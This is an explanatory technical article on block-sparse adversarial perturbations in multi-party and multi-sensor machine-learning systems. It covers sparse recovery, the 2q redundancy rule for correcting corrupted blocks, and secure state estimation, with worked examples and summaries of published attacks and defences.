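# Block-sparse adversarial perturbations and the recovery of true feature vectors

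## Feature vectors, adversarial perturbations and sparse recovery

A block-sparse adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to only a few groups of the numbers that a machine-learning model uses as input. It arises when several sensors, devices or organisations each supply part of the input and an attacker controls some of them. The attacker can put any values into those parts but cannot change the rest. If the parts carry enough overlapping information, a computer can sometimes use the intact ones to recover the original values of the corrupted ones. The mathematics comes mostly from signal processing and statistics, and researchers have since extended it to features that neural networks learn from data.

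### From raw data to a feature vector

A model usually makes its prediction from a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the raw data. For example, Vaizman, Ellis and Lanckriet (2016), in *Recognizing Detailed Human Context In-the-Wild from Smartphones and Smartwatches*, built a system using data from sixty volunteers, who went about their lives for roughly a week with an app on their own phones. Most of them also wore a smartwatch. Every minute, the app recorded 20 seconds of readings. The phone's accelerometer, sampling 40 times a second, produced about 800 readings on each of three axes. The researchers reduced these to 26 numbers, including the average strength of the motion, its spread, the energy in slow and fast vibrations, and the period of the strongest repeating rhythm.

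They did the same for five other sources. The gyroscope, which measures rotation, gave 26 numbers, the watch accelerometer 46, location 17 and sound 26. The state of the phone (battery, wifi, ringer and so on, plus the time of day) gave 34. Concatenating the six lists, or joining them end to end, gives one feature vector of 175 numbers. The part of the vector that comes from each source is called a block, and whoever supplies a block is called a party. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that a label such as "sitting" applies.

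Combining the sensors helped only a little on average. Over 25 labels, the classifier on the concatenated vector reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on minutes when the label applies and minutes when it does not) of 0.77. Classifiers using one sensor ranged from 0.66 for the gyroscope to 0.75 for phone state. Some of the benefit came from situations in which one sensor provided no useful information. For example, volunteers sometimes ran on a treadmill with the phone lying motionless next to them, and the watch still registered the running. For defence against tampering, situations in which the sensors overlap matter more. A watch and a phone in a pocket both register walking, so someone might be able to notice a false watch block and repair it.

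In this system, people designed the features by hand, and the phone sent most of its raw readings to a server. For sound, the phone computed standard acoustic features itself and sent only those, to protect the volunteers' privacy. In many newer systems, the party holding each data source runs its own neural network on the raw data and sends the server only a short vector, called an embedding.

Embeddings suit organisations that cannot share their records with one another. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) defines vertical federated learning as training in which the parties hold different features of the same cases. A bank and an online shop, for example, may hold different facts about the same customers. In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold the same features of different cases. A small experiment on heat stress in corals, *What makes vertical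 federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), shows the usual vertical arrangement. Four parties each send a 64-number embedding to a server, which concatenates them into 256 numbers and classifies the result. During training, the server also tells each party the direction in which its embedding should change to reduce the error. Wu and colleagues note that very few vertical systems have moved from research into real applications. In their survey of public databases, only 0.2% of the potential pairings had records that matched fully.

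*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies the same arrangement at prediction time, with networked sensors as the parties. Each party i of M turns its raw data xᵢ into an embedding hᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ), and the server joins the embeddings into h = [h₁; h₂; …; h_M]. The server never has the raw data, so it cannot check hᵢ against xᵢ.

### Adversarial perturbations, small and unlimited

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class of its own choosing, often with only a minimal perturbation. The perturbation is the difference between what the model receives and what it should have received. Write l* for the true feature vector, h for the received one and e for the perturbation. Then

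h = l* + e.

If an attacker controls only the watch, e is zero everywhere except in the watch's 46 entries. The equation holds for any corruption, since every corruption produces some difference e. Only a claim about what e or l* can look like adds an assumption.

Most research on adversarial examples has assumed that the perturbation e is small. In the typical form, given in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the attacker may add any e whose size, by some chosen measure, is at most a fixed budget ε. A common measure is the largest change to any single number. For images, ε is often about 8/255 of the brightness range of a pixel. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses that budget and finds the resulting change about as noticeable as a minor crop and resize. The restriction makes sense for a picture that a person will also look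 at, because a large change would reveal the attack.

It also helps the defender. The activity classifier adds up weighted features, so a perturbation e shifts its total by w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …, where the w's are the weights. If no entry of e exceeds ε in absolute value, the total can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This shift may still be large when there are many features, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because many tiny changes can all push the total the same way. But training can aim to keep correct predictions further from the decision boundary than this maximum shift.

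An attacker who controls the watch can pick one watch feature with a nonzero weight and send a value large enough to move the total by ten, or by ten million, so there is no ε to put into the calculation. Randomised smoothing, a well-known defence that classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, has a guarantee only while e stays within a certain radius, and Liu and colleagues observe that a compromised device can go far outside it. A check for absurd values would stop the crudest attacks, but not a watch that sends an ordinary block recorded while the wearer was asleep when the wearer is actually running.

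The only remaining limit on this attacker is the number of blocks it controls. Any defence that relies on that limit needs a measure of e that depends on how many blocks have changed.

### Four measures of a vector

Take a short perturbation of six numbers in three blocks of two:

e = (3, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, −5).

| Measure | Rule | Value for e |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | count the nonzero entries | 3 |
| ℓ1 | add the absolute values | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 |
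| ℓ2 | square the entries, add, take the root (Euclidean length) | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| ℓ2,1 | take the Euclidean length of each block, then add | 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 |

Two of the three blocks are nonzero. The third block counts as corrupted even though one of its entries is zero, because the attacker may put any values inside a block, including zeros. In *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Eldar and Mishali (2008) call a vector block k-sparse if at most k of its blocks are nonzero, so this vector is block 2-sparse.

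If e is multiplied by a thousand, its ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ2,1 values all grow a thousandfold, but it still has three nonzero entries in two blocks. For this reason ℓ0, which counts the nonzero entries, is not a true norm, although it is still called one. Because counts ignore size, they are the natural measure of an attacker who can send numbers of any size. But they are hard to minimise by computer, because they jump from one whole number to the next and leave no slope to follow. The ℓ1 and ℓ2,1 measures are convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so a method that keeps moving downhill does not get stuck in a false minimum.

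The ℓ2,1 norm can stand in for the number of nonzero blocks because, at a fixed Euclidean length, it is smaller when the perturbation is concentrated in fewer blocks. A perturbation of Euclidean length 10 has an ℓ2,1 norm of 10 if it lies in one block. If it is spread evenly over four blocks, each block has length 5 and the ℓ2,1 norm is 20. Minimising the ℓ2,1 norm therefore tends to set whole blocks to zero, but it doesn't promote zeros inside the blocks that remain.

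### Sparse recovery

A linear system with more unknowns than equations has either no solution or infinitely many. Sparse recovery is based on the observation that, even when there are infinitely many, there may be only one in which most of the unknowns are zero.

Suppose the phone's accelerometer, its gyroscope and the watch each report a walker's steps per minute, and the server receives (110, 110, 60). Honest devices would agree, so any disagreement must come from the perturbation e = (e₁, e₂, e₃). Comparing each phone sensor with the watch gives two equations:

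e₁ − e₃ = 50 and e₂ − e₃ = 50.

The system has three unknowns and infinitely many solutions. For instance, if e = (0, 0, −50), the watch is wrong and the true rate is 110. If e = (50, 50, 0), both phone sensors are wrong and the true rate is 60. If e = (20, 20, −30), all three readings are wrong and the true rate is 90. Only (0, 0, −50) has a single nonzero entry, so if at most one device is wrong, the server can identify it and recover the correct reading, however large the error.

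In general, call a vector s-sparse if at most s of its entries are nonzero. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) states that every s-sparse vector is the only s-sparse solution of its equations exactly when no nonzero vector with 2s or fewer nonzero entries makes every equation's left-hand side zero. This is because two different s-sparse solutions of the same equations would differ by a vector with at most 2s nonzero entries, and that difference would make every left-hand side zero. In the example, the only nonzero vectors that make both comparisons zero have three equal entries, such as (1, 1, 1). The rule with s = 1 forbids only vectors with one or two nonzero entries, so one liar can always be identified. If two liars agree with each other, the server would accept what they report. The rule also implies that at least 2s equations are necessary, and the example has exactly that many.

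Knowing how the unknowns are grouped into blocks can settle an otherwise ambiguous case. Eldar and Mishali give a system of four equations in six unknowns, split into three blocks of two. Before they rescale the system, the coefficients of the second unknown minus those of the sixth equal the coefficients of the third minus twice those of the fourth. The vectors (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, −2, 0, 0) therefore produce identical readings. If only one block can be nonzero, the second vector is the answer, because its nonzero entries are both in the middle block while those of the first are in different blocks.

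A unique answer can still be hard to find. The direct method tries every set of nonzero positions, and the number of sets grows very quickly with the length of the vector. Uniqueness also doesn't ensure that the answer stays close to the truth when the readings contain a little noise. Much of the field consists of conditions under which minimizing a convex measure finds the sparse answer quickly and keeps the error small when the noise is small.

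### Compressed sensing and robust regression

Compressed sensing and robust regression both developed these ideas, but for different unknowns. Compressed sensing aims to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Robust regression aims to estimate a quantity that need not be sparse, using more measurements than strictly necessary, some of them badly wrong. In that case the residuals are sparse, meaning that most measurements match what the right answer predicts. Kekatos and Giannakis (2010), in *From Sparse Signals to Sparse Residuals for Robust Sensing*, draw this contrast for networks of unreliable sensors and look for the answer that agrees completely with as many sensors as possible.

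In the walking example, the robust answer is 110, which leaves residuals of 0, 0 and −50. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the ℓ2 norm of the residuals, gives the average of the three reports, about 93, which matches none of them. Minimising the ℓ1 norm gives the middle report, 110. If the watch sent a million instead of 60, the average would exceed 333,000, but the middle report would still be 110.

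*Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) showed how to turn one problem into the other. Candes and Tao write the measurements as y = Af + e, where f is the wanted quantity, A is a known table of coefficients with more rows than columns, and e is a sparse vector of arbitrary errors. They choose a second table F for which FA = 0. Applying F to the measurements removes f and leaves Fy = Fe, an ordinary compressed-sensing problem with e as the sparse unknown. The two comparisons with the watch likewise cancelled the true step rate and left equations in the errors alone. Once e is known, subtracting it from y gives the clean measurements.

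### Describing what clean vectors look like

All of this depends on knowing how uncorrupted blocks relate to one another. In the walking example, clean vectors have the form (a, a, a), so they lie on a straight line through the origin of three-dimensional space. This line is a subspace, a flat set that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. Planes through the origin and their higher-dimensional counterparts are also subspaces.

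Real features are seldom related this simply. A faster walk changes the rhythm at the hip, the swing of the wrist and the sound of footsteps, but not in fixed proportion. Clean vectors may then lie near a manifold, a set that can curve but looks flat from close up, like the surface of the Earth. In both cases, the set has fewer dimensions than the space around it, so some blocks carry information about the others.

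Nobody can write down the equation of such a surface for 175 sensor features, so researchers train a network called an autoencoder to approximate it. Its encoder compresses a vector of n numbers to a shorter code of m numbers, and its decoder expands the code back to n. *Context-dependent manifold learning* (2026) describes how training adjusts both parts together to minimise the average squared distance between each training vector and its reconstruction. Because the code is shorter than the vector, the network can succeed only by exploiting regularities in the data. The set of all its possible outputs is the learned manifold. A clean vector should come back almost unchanged, and Liu and colleagues use this as their mathematical description of a clean feature vector. The accuracy of this description depends on the training data, and a network with a low average error can still make large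 errors on unusual clean vectors.

### Guarantees and test results

Researchers support claims about defences with two kinds of evidence, guarantees and test results. A guarantee is a theorem that, for every perturbation meeting certain conditions, the output is correct or within a known distance of correct. The rule for the three step counters has such a guarantee, which covers every false number a single device could send, including those no attacker has thought of. A test result is a measurement, such as the share of cases a model classifies correctly under a particular attack on a particular dataset, and a stronger attack can lower it.

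According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences tested against weak attacks, which stronger attacks later break. NIST calls for tests with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, and lists certified methods among the most promising directions. But a guarantee holds only under its conditions. A theorem that assumes one device sends false readings does not cover two such devices, and a theorem about vectors on a learned manifold does not cover a genuine reading that falls off it.

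## Why an attack on some parties is block-sparse

The perturbation is block-sparse because the attacker can change only what its own parties send. Suppose it controls q of the M parties. It chooses which q, may know the server's model and every other party's data, and can make its own parties send any numbers. Each of the other M − q parties sends its true block, so hᵢ = lᵢ* and its part of the perturbation, eᵢ = hᵢ − lᵢ*, is exactly zero. Therefore e is zero outside q blocks. The server does not know which blocks these are, and the values inside them are unbounded.

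Holding a photograph up to a party's camera, editing its stored data, changing its neural network or rewriting its message on the way to the server all change the same block. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a company adds carefully computed noise to its own data and network. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which every party is honest and an outsider alters the messages on some of the channels to the server.

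The attacker in Yao and colleagues' paper has limited computing power and bandwidth, so it can attack only C of the M channels at a time, but it can change its choice after seeing how well earlier attempts worked. The paper treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each possible set of C channels is an option and the attacker learns by trial which has the highest success rate. An attacker who searches this way tends to find the most harmful set, so a defence has to work for the worst set of q parties, not just a typical one. Liu and colleagues accordingly require the condition in their main guarantee to hold for every possible set of q blocks.

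Corrupted parties may also work together. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of hijacked drones that form their own network and pool what they observe. They assume a capable attacker because underestimating one leads to overconfidence in the system's security. Their attack takes place during training, but the same reasoning applies at prediction time. When parties collude, the nonzero blocks of e in h = l* + e can be consistent with one another and can depend on all of l*. A defence therefore has no basis for assuming that the errors look random or are independent of the data.

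The block-sparse model also sets no limit on the size of the changes, so it covers small changes as well as large ones. Real attackers may well prefer small changes. Yao and colleagues cap each change at a fraction of the range of values in the embeddings under attack, so that a simple check for unusual magnitudes will not catch it.

### Corrupted blocks and missing blocks

A compromised party can also stay silent. Liu and colleagues define three threat models, and in each the attacker compromises at most a fraction α of the M parties. In threat model A, the compromised parties all send false embeddings, which the attacker chooses jointly to push the prediction towards a label it wants. In threat model B, they send nothing. In threat model C, some send false embeddings and the others send nothing, and the two groups together contain at most αM parties. With ten parties and α = 0.3, for example,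 two could send false embeddings and one could send nothing. In an untargeted version of these attacks, the attacker only wants the prediction to be wrong.

If Ω is the set of blocks that arrive, the server works with h_Ω = l*_Ω + e_Ω. Under threat model B, Ω is smaller than the full set but e_Ω is zero, so every number that arrives is correct. Blocks can also go missing without an attacker, for instance when a phone's owner does not let an app use the microphone.

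A corrupted block is harder to handle than a missing one, called an erasure, because the server can identify which block is missing, while a corrupted block looks like any other. In the walking example, if two of the three step counters send nothing, the third still gives the right answer, but if those two report the same false rate, the server accepts it.

The same difference appears when the blocks are not simple copies. Suppose there are five parties and two possible clean vectors, l and l′, that differ in blocks 1 to 4 and agree in block 5. Any two erasures leave at least two blocks in which l and l′ differ, so the server can still tell which is true. Now suppose l is true and the attacker corrupts parties 1 and 2, sending the blocks that l′ would have there. The received vector matches l′ in blocks 1 and 2, l in blocks 3 and 4, and both in block 5. The server would receive the same vector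 if l′ were true and the attacker had corrupted parties 3 and 4 instead. Both explanations require exactly two corrupted parties, so the server cannot determine which vector is true.

Two clean vectors can thus become indistinguishable after q erasures only if they differ in at most q blocks, but q corruptions can confuse vectors that differ in as many as 2q. *Sparsity in control problems*, a survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), gives the corresponding theorem for sensors that monitor a machine or a power network. Engineers call a system s-sparse observable if they can still work out its state after removing any s sensors. They can uniquely recover the state under attacks on s sensors exactly when the system is 2s-sparse observable. Tolerating a corruption therefore takes as much redundancy as tolerating two erasures. The extra redundancy is needed only because the server doesn't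 know which blocks are false. If it did, it could delete them and treat them as erasures. An attacker therefore has good reason to send false blocks instead of withholding them, and Liu and colleagues report that withholding alone was not very effective.

### What block structure adds to ordinary sparsity

If ten parties each send 32 numbers and three of the parties are corrupted, the attacker can alter 96 of the 320 coordinates, or 30%. A method based on ordinary sparsity would treat e as a vector with up to 96 nonzero entries anywhere. There are more than 10⁸³ ways to choose 96 coordinates out of 320, but only 120 ways to choose three parties out of ten. Specifying the right set takes about 278 bits for the coordinates and seven for the parties.

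Nearly all of those 10⁸³ sets correspond to attacks that this attacker cannot carry out. A perturbation of 96 scattered coordinates might change nine or ten numbers from each of the ten parties, so the attacker would need to control them all. If the server prepares for such attacks, it needs redundancy to rule out perturbations this attacker could not have made.

For a small system, the server could try all 120 sets, checking each time whether some clean vector matches the other seven blocks exactly. But with 30 corrupted parties out of 100, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ sets, too many to try.

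Fewer candidate sets also mean that recovery can succeed with fewer equations. As *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) explains, part of the measurement requirement comes from having to identify which set of positions is in use, and restricting the allowed sets reduces that part. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) gives the saving for random measurements. In the notation used here, with blocks of d numbers, the required number of measurements grows in proportion to

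dq + q log(M/q)

when the method uses the block structure, and to

dq log(M/q)

when it does not. The term dq is the number of unknown values inside the corrupted blocks, and no knowledge of their positions removes it. Block structure only reduces the cost of finding the blocks. For three corrupted parties out of ten, log(M/q) is about 1.2 and the two expressions are close. For three out of a thousand it is about 5.8, and the saving is large.

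In an experiment from the same work, a block-based version of a standard recovery algorithm reconstructed a signal of 4,096 numbers from 960 random measurements. The signal was divided into 64 blocks, six of which were nonzero. The ordinary version of the algorithm put nonzero values in the wrong places and shrank the true ones. Here, the measurements of e are the relations that clean vectors obey, such as the comparisons between the phone sensors and the watch. These relations come from the data and are not random, so the formulas indicate why blocks help but do not give the number of corrupted parties a particular system can tolerate.

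Blocks can have different lengths, and each corrupted block counts once regardless of its length. Eldar and Mishali point out that block sparsity becomes ordinary sparsity when every block has length one.

### The feature-flipping attack

Liu and colleagues devised an attack that shows how little an attacker needs to know. In their feature-flipping attack, each corrupted party computes its embedding honestly, reverses the sign of every entry and multiplies the result by an amplification factor A. It sends

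hᵢ = −A lᵢ*,

so its block of the perturbation is

eᵢ = hᵢ − lᵢ* = −(1 + A) lᵢ*.

All the other blocks of e are zero. If the true block is (2, −1) and A = 10, the party sends (−20, 10), so the perturbation is (−22, 11). The party needs only its own embedding, not the server's model, the training data, the correct label or any other party's features.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier that adds up the parties' contributions and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. If ten parties each contribute 0.5, the total is 5 and the output is "yes". If one party then flips its features with A = 10, its contribution becomes −5, while the other nine still add up to 4.5. The total is now −0.5, so the output is "no".

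Replacing h with the nearest vector in the clean subspace also does not remove the error. This projection removes only the part of e that is perpendicular to the subspace. Because the flipped block points opposite to the true one, e also has a component along the true vector l*, which lies in the subspace. If the ten true blocks have equal length and one party flips its block with A = 10, the component of h in the direction of l* falls from 1 times the length of l* to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 times. Projection leaves this component unchanged, so the projected vector still has a slightly negative component along l*. The error grows with A.

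At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues also test an attacker who knows the server's model and the honest blocks. The attacker repeatedly adjusts its own blocks in whichever direction moves the prediction towards its target label. Liu and colleagues omit the usual step that pulls the perturbation back within a size limit. The resulting e has no simple formula, but its nonzero blocks are in the same places.

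### Other sources of the same structure

A single hijacked sensor produces a block-sparse perturbation when its readings are recorded over time. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) arranges the errors in a table with one row per sensor and one column per time step. The rows of intact sensors contain only zeros, while the rows of attacked sensors can contain any values. With four sensors, four time steps and an attack on two sensors, eight of the sixteen entries may be wrong. Eight entries could be chosen from the table in 12,870 ways, but only six of those choices consist of two full rows.

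This assumes that the attacker keeps the same sensors throughout. Ballotta and colleagues consider this realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes a long time compared with the period the calculation covers. Without some such assumption, more readings would not help, since each could add a new unknown error. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) warns that estimators designed for a constant set of compromised sensors fail if the set changes over time. Yao and colleagues' attacker, who switches channels between rounds, would be a problem for a server that pooled many rounds in this way. For any single prediction, however, at most C blocks are wrong.

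Models that combine several kinds of input, or modalities, have natural blocks too. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked one modality out of three in systems for recognising actions, detecting objects on the road and judging a speaker's sentiment. The perturbations were small as well as block-sparse. Standard models still failed, even though the other two inputs were clean. A block-sparse attack often leaves the server with enough good information to resist it, but an ordinary model has no built-in tendency to use that information.

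*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaces one or more whole modalities of an example (video, sound or text) with material about something else. Human annotators judged that a model should decline to answer in about 98% of the cases with all three replaced, but in at most 4% of those with two replaced. This is encouraging for a system in which most blocks are wrong, at least when the false blocks are not coordinated. The benchmark draws each replacement independently at random, so two false inputs generally do not support each other, whereas a colluding attacker would make them agree.

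An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker in front of a camera, is a spatial example of a block-sparse attack. If the server divides the image into square tiles, the patch changes only the tiles it touches. A patch the size of one tile touches at most four. The fixed range of pixel values limits the change to each tile, but the change can still be far larger than the barely visible perturbations in most research on adversarial images.

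### When the model is false

Block sparsity fails most clearly when the attacker can reach every block. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) observes that most existing attacks on multimodal models perturb all the modalities at once. All M blocks of e are then nonzero, however small the changes are, although some dense attacks are block-sparse in other coordinates. Ordinary sensor noise also adds a small error to every block, and a practical method has to tolerate these errors as well as the few large ones.

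An attack may still be confined to one party when the blocks are mixed before they reach the server, but the server can no longer see them separately. In *PBM-VFL* (Tran, Castiglia and colleagues, 2025), the server learns only the sum of the parties' embeddings. Each pair of parties shares secret random numbers, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts, so that they cancel in the total. If ten parties each send 32 numbers, the server ends up with 32 numbers instead of 320. One false embedding can change all 32, and the server has no separate blocks to compare. *Compressed-VFL* (2022) notes that this kind of protection is available whenever the server's model takes the sum of the embeddings as its input. Summing gives the parties more privacy, but it hides the individual embeddings that recovery needs. This conflict does not arise in *PBM-VFL*, which assumes that every party follows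 the protocol.

If the mixing is milder, the perturbation may stay block-sparse but have more nonzero blocks. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) study a system whose state at each time step depends on the previous one, with an attacker who corrupts the whole state at s of the steps. They compare each state with the one predicted from the state before it. A corrupted state affects its comparisons with both the previous state and the next, so s corruptions produce up to 2s nonzero blocks, which is still block-sparse if s is small. A neural network layer that combines every input with every other can spread one bad block over all its outputs, in which case it is better for the server to repair the vector before that layer. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a defence based on this principle, which cleans each modality separately before the system fuses them.

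Counting corrupted parties can also mislead when the parties share a component. Yang and colleagues justify their single-source attacker by noting that modalities seldom fail together, particularly if the sensors are not coupled. But one of their tests uses a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a depth map computed from stereo images, so anything that dazzles the cameras could corrupt two of the three. Liu and colleagues divide the smartphone data into ten parties, but most of these are sensors or records on the same phone. Malicious software that controlled the phone would control most of the blocks, so it would then make sense to count devices instead of parties.

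If an attacker controls most of the blocks, the equation still holds but can't be used to recover the true feature vectors. Ballotta and colleagues' survey states that secure estimation is impossible when more than half of the sensors are under attack, and the requirement of 2s-sparse observability also rules out exactly half. In much of vertical federated learning, a single cheating party is enough to corrupt half the blocks. Huang and colleagues describe the typical system as having just two parties with features, a "task party" such as a bank, which wants the prediction, and a "data party" such as a payment company, which sells it extra information. A cheating data party's false embeddings can also resemble honest ones, and the existing detectors that Huang and colleagues tried caught only about 29% of them on average.

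The bank has one advantage over a server with two anonymous sensors: it trusts its own block, so it knows to suspect the other. It can treat the payment company's block as an erasure and try to reconstruct it from its own features. But this works only to the extent that the bank's data already determine the company's true features, and the bank did not need to buy information it could already infer.

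## How much redundancy recovery requires

If two clean vectors could both have led to the same received blocks, no method can determine which one is true, however long it runs. Whether this can happen depends on how many blocks differ between clean vectors.

### The 2q rule

For any set of clean vectors with M blocks each, a server can recover the true vector from every corruption of up to q blocks if and only if every two different clean vectors differ in more than 2q blocks.

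To prove that the server needs this much redundancy, suppose that l and l′ are both clean and that their difference v = l − l′ is nonzero in at most 2q blocks. Divide those blocks into two groups with at most q in each. Let h match l′ in the first group, l in the second, and both everywhere else. If l is true, an attacker who controls the first group can make the server receive h. If l′ is true, an attacker who controls the second group can make it receive the same h. Any answer the server gives is therefore wrong in at least one of the two cases.

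To prove that this much is enough, suppose that two explanations fit the same received vector, so that

h = l + e = l′ + e′,

where e and e′ are each nonzero in at most q blocks. Then l − l′ = e′ − e, and the right-hand side is nonzero in at most 2q blocks. If different clean vectors always differ in more than 2q blocks, l and l′ must be the same vector. The server can find it by searching for the clean vector that differs from h in the fewest blocks. The true vector differs from h in at most q blocks, so the winner of the search does too, and the two must coincide.

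Researchers call this search ℓ0 decoding. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proved that, for linear systems, ℓ0 decoding corrects as many false sensors as any decoder can. It is usually too slow for large systems. Minimising the ℓ2,1 norm instead is much faster but works only under a stricter condition.

If q blocks are missing and none are false, recovery is possible when any two clean vectors differ in more than q blocks. If q blocks are false and r others are missing, any two clean vectors must differ in more than 2q + r blocks.

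Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code can correct q wrong symbols when every distance exceeds 2q. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, treat everything one sensor reports as a single symbol and derive the limits for sensor attacks this way. Detecting an attack without correcting it requires only a distance greater than q, because the attacker then cannot turn one clean vector into another. Mishra and colleagues point out that the argument also works for nonlinear systems, and the proof above does not require the clean set to be flat either.

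### Two systems with five parties

Suppose five parties all send the same embedding a, so clean vectors have the form (a, a, a, a, a). Any two different clean vectors then differ in all five blocks. Five is more than 2 × 2 but less than 2 × 3, so the server can correct two corruptions but not three. It does this by accepting the embedding that at least three parties report. It can also tolerate four erasures, since the remaining block still contains a.

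Now suppose that five sensors each report a different combination of two unknowns, x₁ and x₂:

x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, x₁ + 2x₂.

These combinations are in general position, so any two readings determine both unknowns. Two different clean vectors can therefore agree in at most one reading and must differ in at least four. Since four is more than 2 × 1 but not more than 2 × 2, the system tolerates one corruption but not two. It can instead tolerate three erasures, because the two remaining readings still determine both unknowns.

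If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, for example, the correct readings are (3, 1, 4, 2, 5). Suppose the attacker changes the third to 9. The true vector still matches the four unchanged readings, while any other clean vector can match at most one of them and the altered one.

With two false sensors, the server might receive (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). If both unknowns are 0, the second and third sensors are false. But if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the honest readings are (0, 1, 1, −1, 2), and the fourth and fifth sensors are false. The server cannot tell from the readings which explanation is correct.

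The second system tolerates less because its readings have to determine more. If M sensors each send one number about k unknowns in general position, two clean vectors can agree in up to k − 1 readings, and the 2q rule becomes

q ≤ (M − k)/2.

Each extra unknown requires one more reading, and each extra false sensor requires two more. When every party sends a block of d numbers, k is replaced by k/d rounded up, the fewest blocks that can determine the unknowns. For instance, if ten parties each send 32 numbers and the clean vectors form a subspace of 128 dimensions, four blocks can determine the rest and the server can correct three corrupted blocks. This is the best case for a subspace of that size. Real sensors often overlap unevenly and tolerate fewer corruptions.

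### Why half the blocks is the limit

Two vectors with M blocks can differ in at most M of them, so the rule requires M to be greater than 2q. An attacker who controls at least half the blocks can make any two clean vectors indistinguishable. Better knowledge of the clean set does not change this, because the proof applies to any two vectors that remain in it. Information about the attacker can help, such as knowing that a particular party is honest or that the errors cannot exceed a certain size.

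Wei Liu disputes this limit in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025). In one of the paper's simulations, an attacker corrupts four of six sensors, and each sensor's readings over four time steps are enough to calculate the state of the system. The two uncorrupted sensors give the same state and the four corrupted ones give four different states, so the method picks the state that occurs twice. But the false states differ because the simulated attacker adds unrelated constants and waves to the readings. A better attacker would choose one false state and make each of the four sensors report what it would read in that state. The method would then pick the false state, because it would occur four times and the true state only twice.

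Wei Liu derives the equations that such an attack must satisfy and considers the attack very hard to carry out, partly because the attacker would need exact knowledge of the system. Security research normally assumes the attacker has that knowledge, as Mishra and colleagues do. The method may work against careless attackers, but it does not change the worst case.

A server with too little redundancy for exact recovery can sometimes still produce a short list. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, set out three cases for a linear system with up to s false sensors:

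| The remaining sensors still determine the state after removing | States that could explain the readings |
|---|---|
| any 2s sensors | only the true one |
| any s sensors, but not any 2s | a finite number |
| fewer than s sensors | possibly infinitely many |

In the middle case, each guess about which sensors are uncorrupted gives at most one state, so the list is no longer than the number of guesses. In one of Wei Liu's examples, two of the three sensors are corrupted, and the list is (1, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 2). The first is the true state, but the server cannot identify it. Tan and colleagues use such a list for control by choosing an action that is safe for every state on it.

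### Sensors that report over time

Control engineers study the same question under the name secure state estimation. The state might be the position and speed of a vehicle, which sensors measure repeatedly. In the linear version, the state changes according to x(t+1) = Ax(t) and the sensor readings are y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where A and C are known matrices and e(t) contains the attacker's changes. One sensor's readings over T time steps form a block.

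Fawzi and colleagues proved that a server can correct q false sensors if and only if every nonzero difference in the starting state changes the readings of more than 2q sensors at some point during the T steps. This is the 2q rule, where v is the resulting change in the readings.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* gives an equivalent test, the 2s-sparse observability described earlier, which requires that the remaining readings still determine the state after any 2s sensors are removed. The two conditions are equivalent because removing a set of 2s sensors makes two states look identical exactly when their readings differ only at those sensors. The test takes a finite number of calculations, though the number can be very large. Ballotta and colleagues include both conditions in their survey of sparsity in control problems.

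Detecting an attack requires only that the system remain observable after any q sensors are removed. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) proves this equivalence for measurements stacked by sensor, where each sensor's measurements form a block in the sense used here.

Repeated readings can add redundancy. If five sensors each report one combination of two unknowns at a single time step, they tolerate one false sensor. Over two time steps, each sensor sends two numbers, which in almost all linear systems are enough to determine the state. The five sensors then work like five copies of the same embedding and tolerate two false ones. More generally, Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost all linear systems tolerate any number of false sensors below half the total once the number of time steps equals the number of unknowns. More time steps never raise this limit.

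Some ordinary systems are exceptions. If three of a vehicle's five sensors measure only speed and the other two measure position, only the two position readings depend on where the vehicle started. The server then cannot correct a single false position sensor, however long it collects readings, because it cannot tell which of the two is false.

*A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the removal test to nonlinear systems. Any two different states must produce different readings in at least one remaining sensor. The same condition can describe features on a curved clean set, although checking it is harder than checking whether linear equations have a unique solution.

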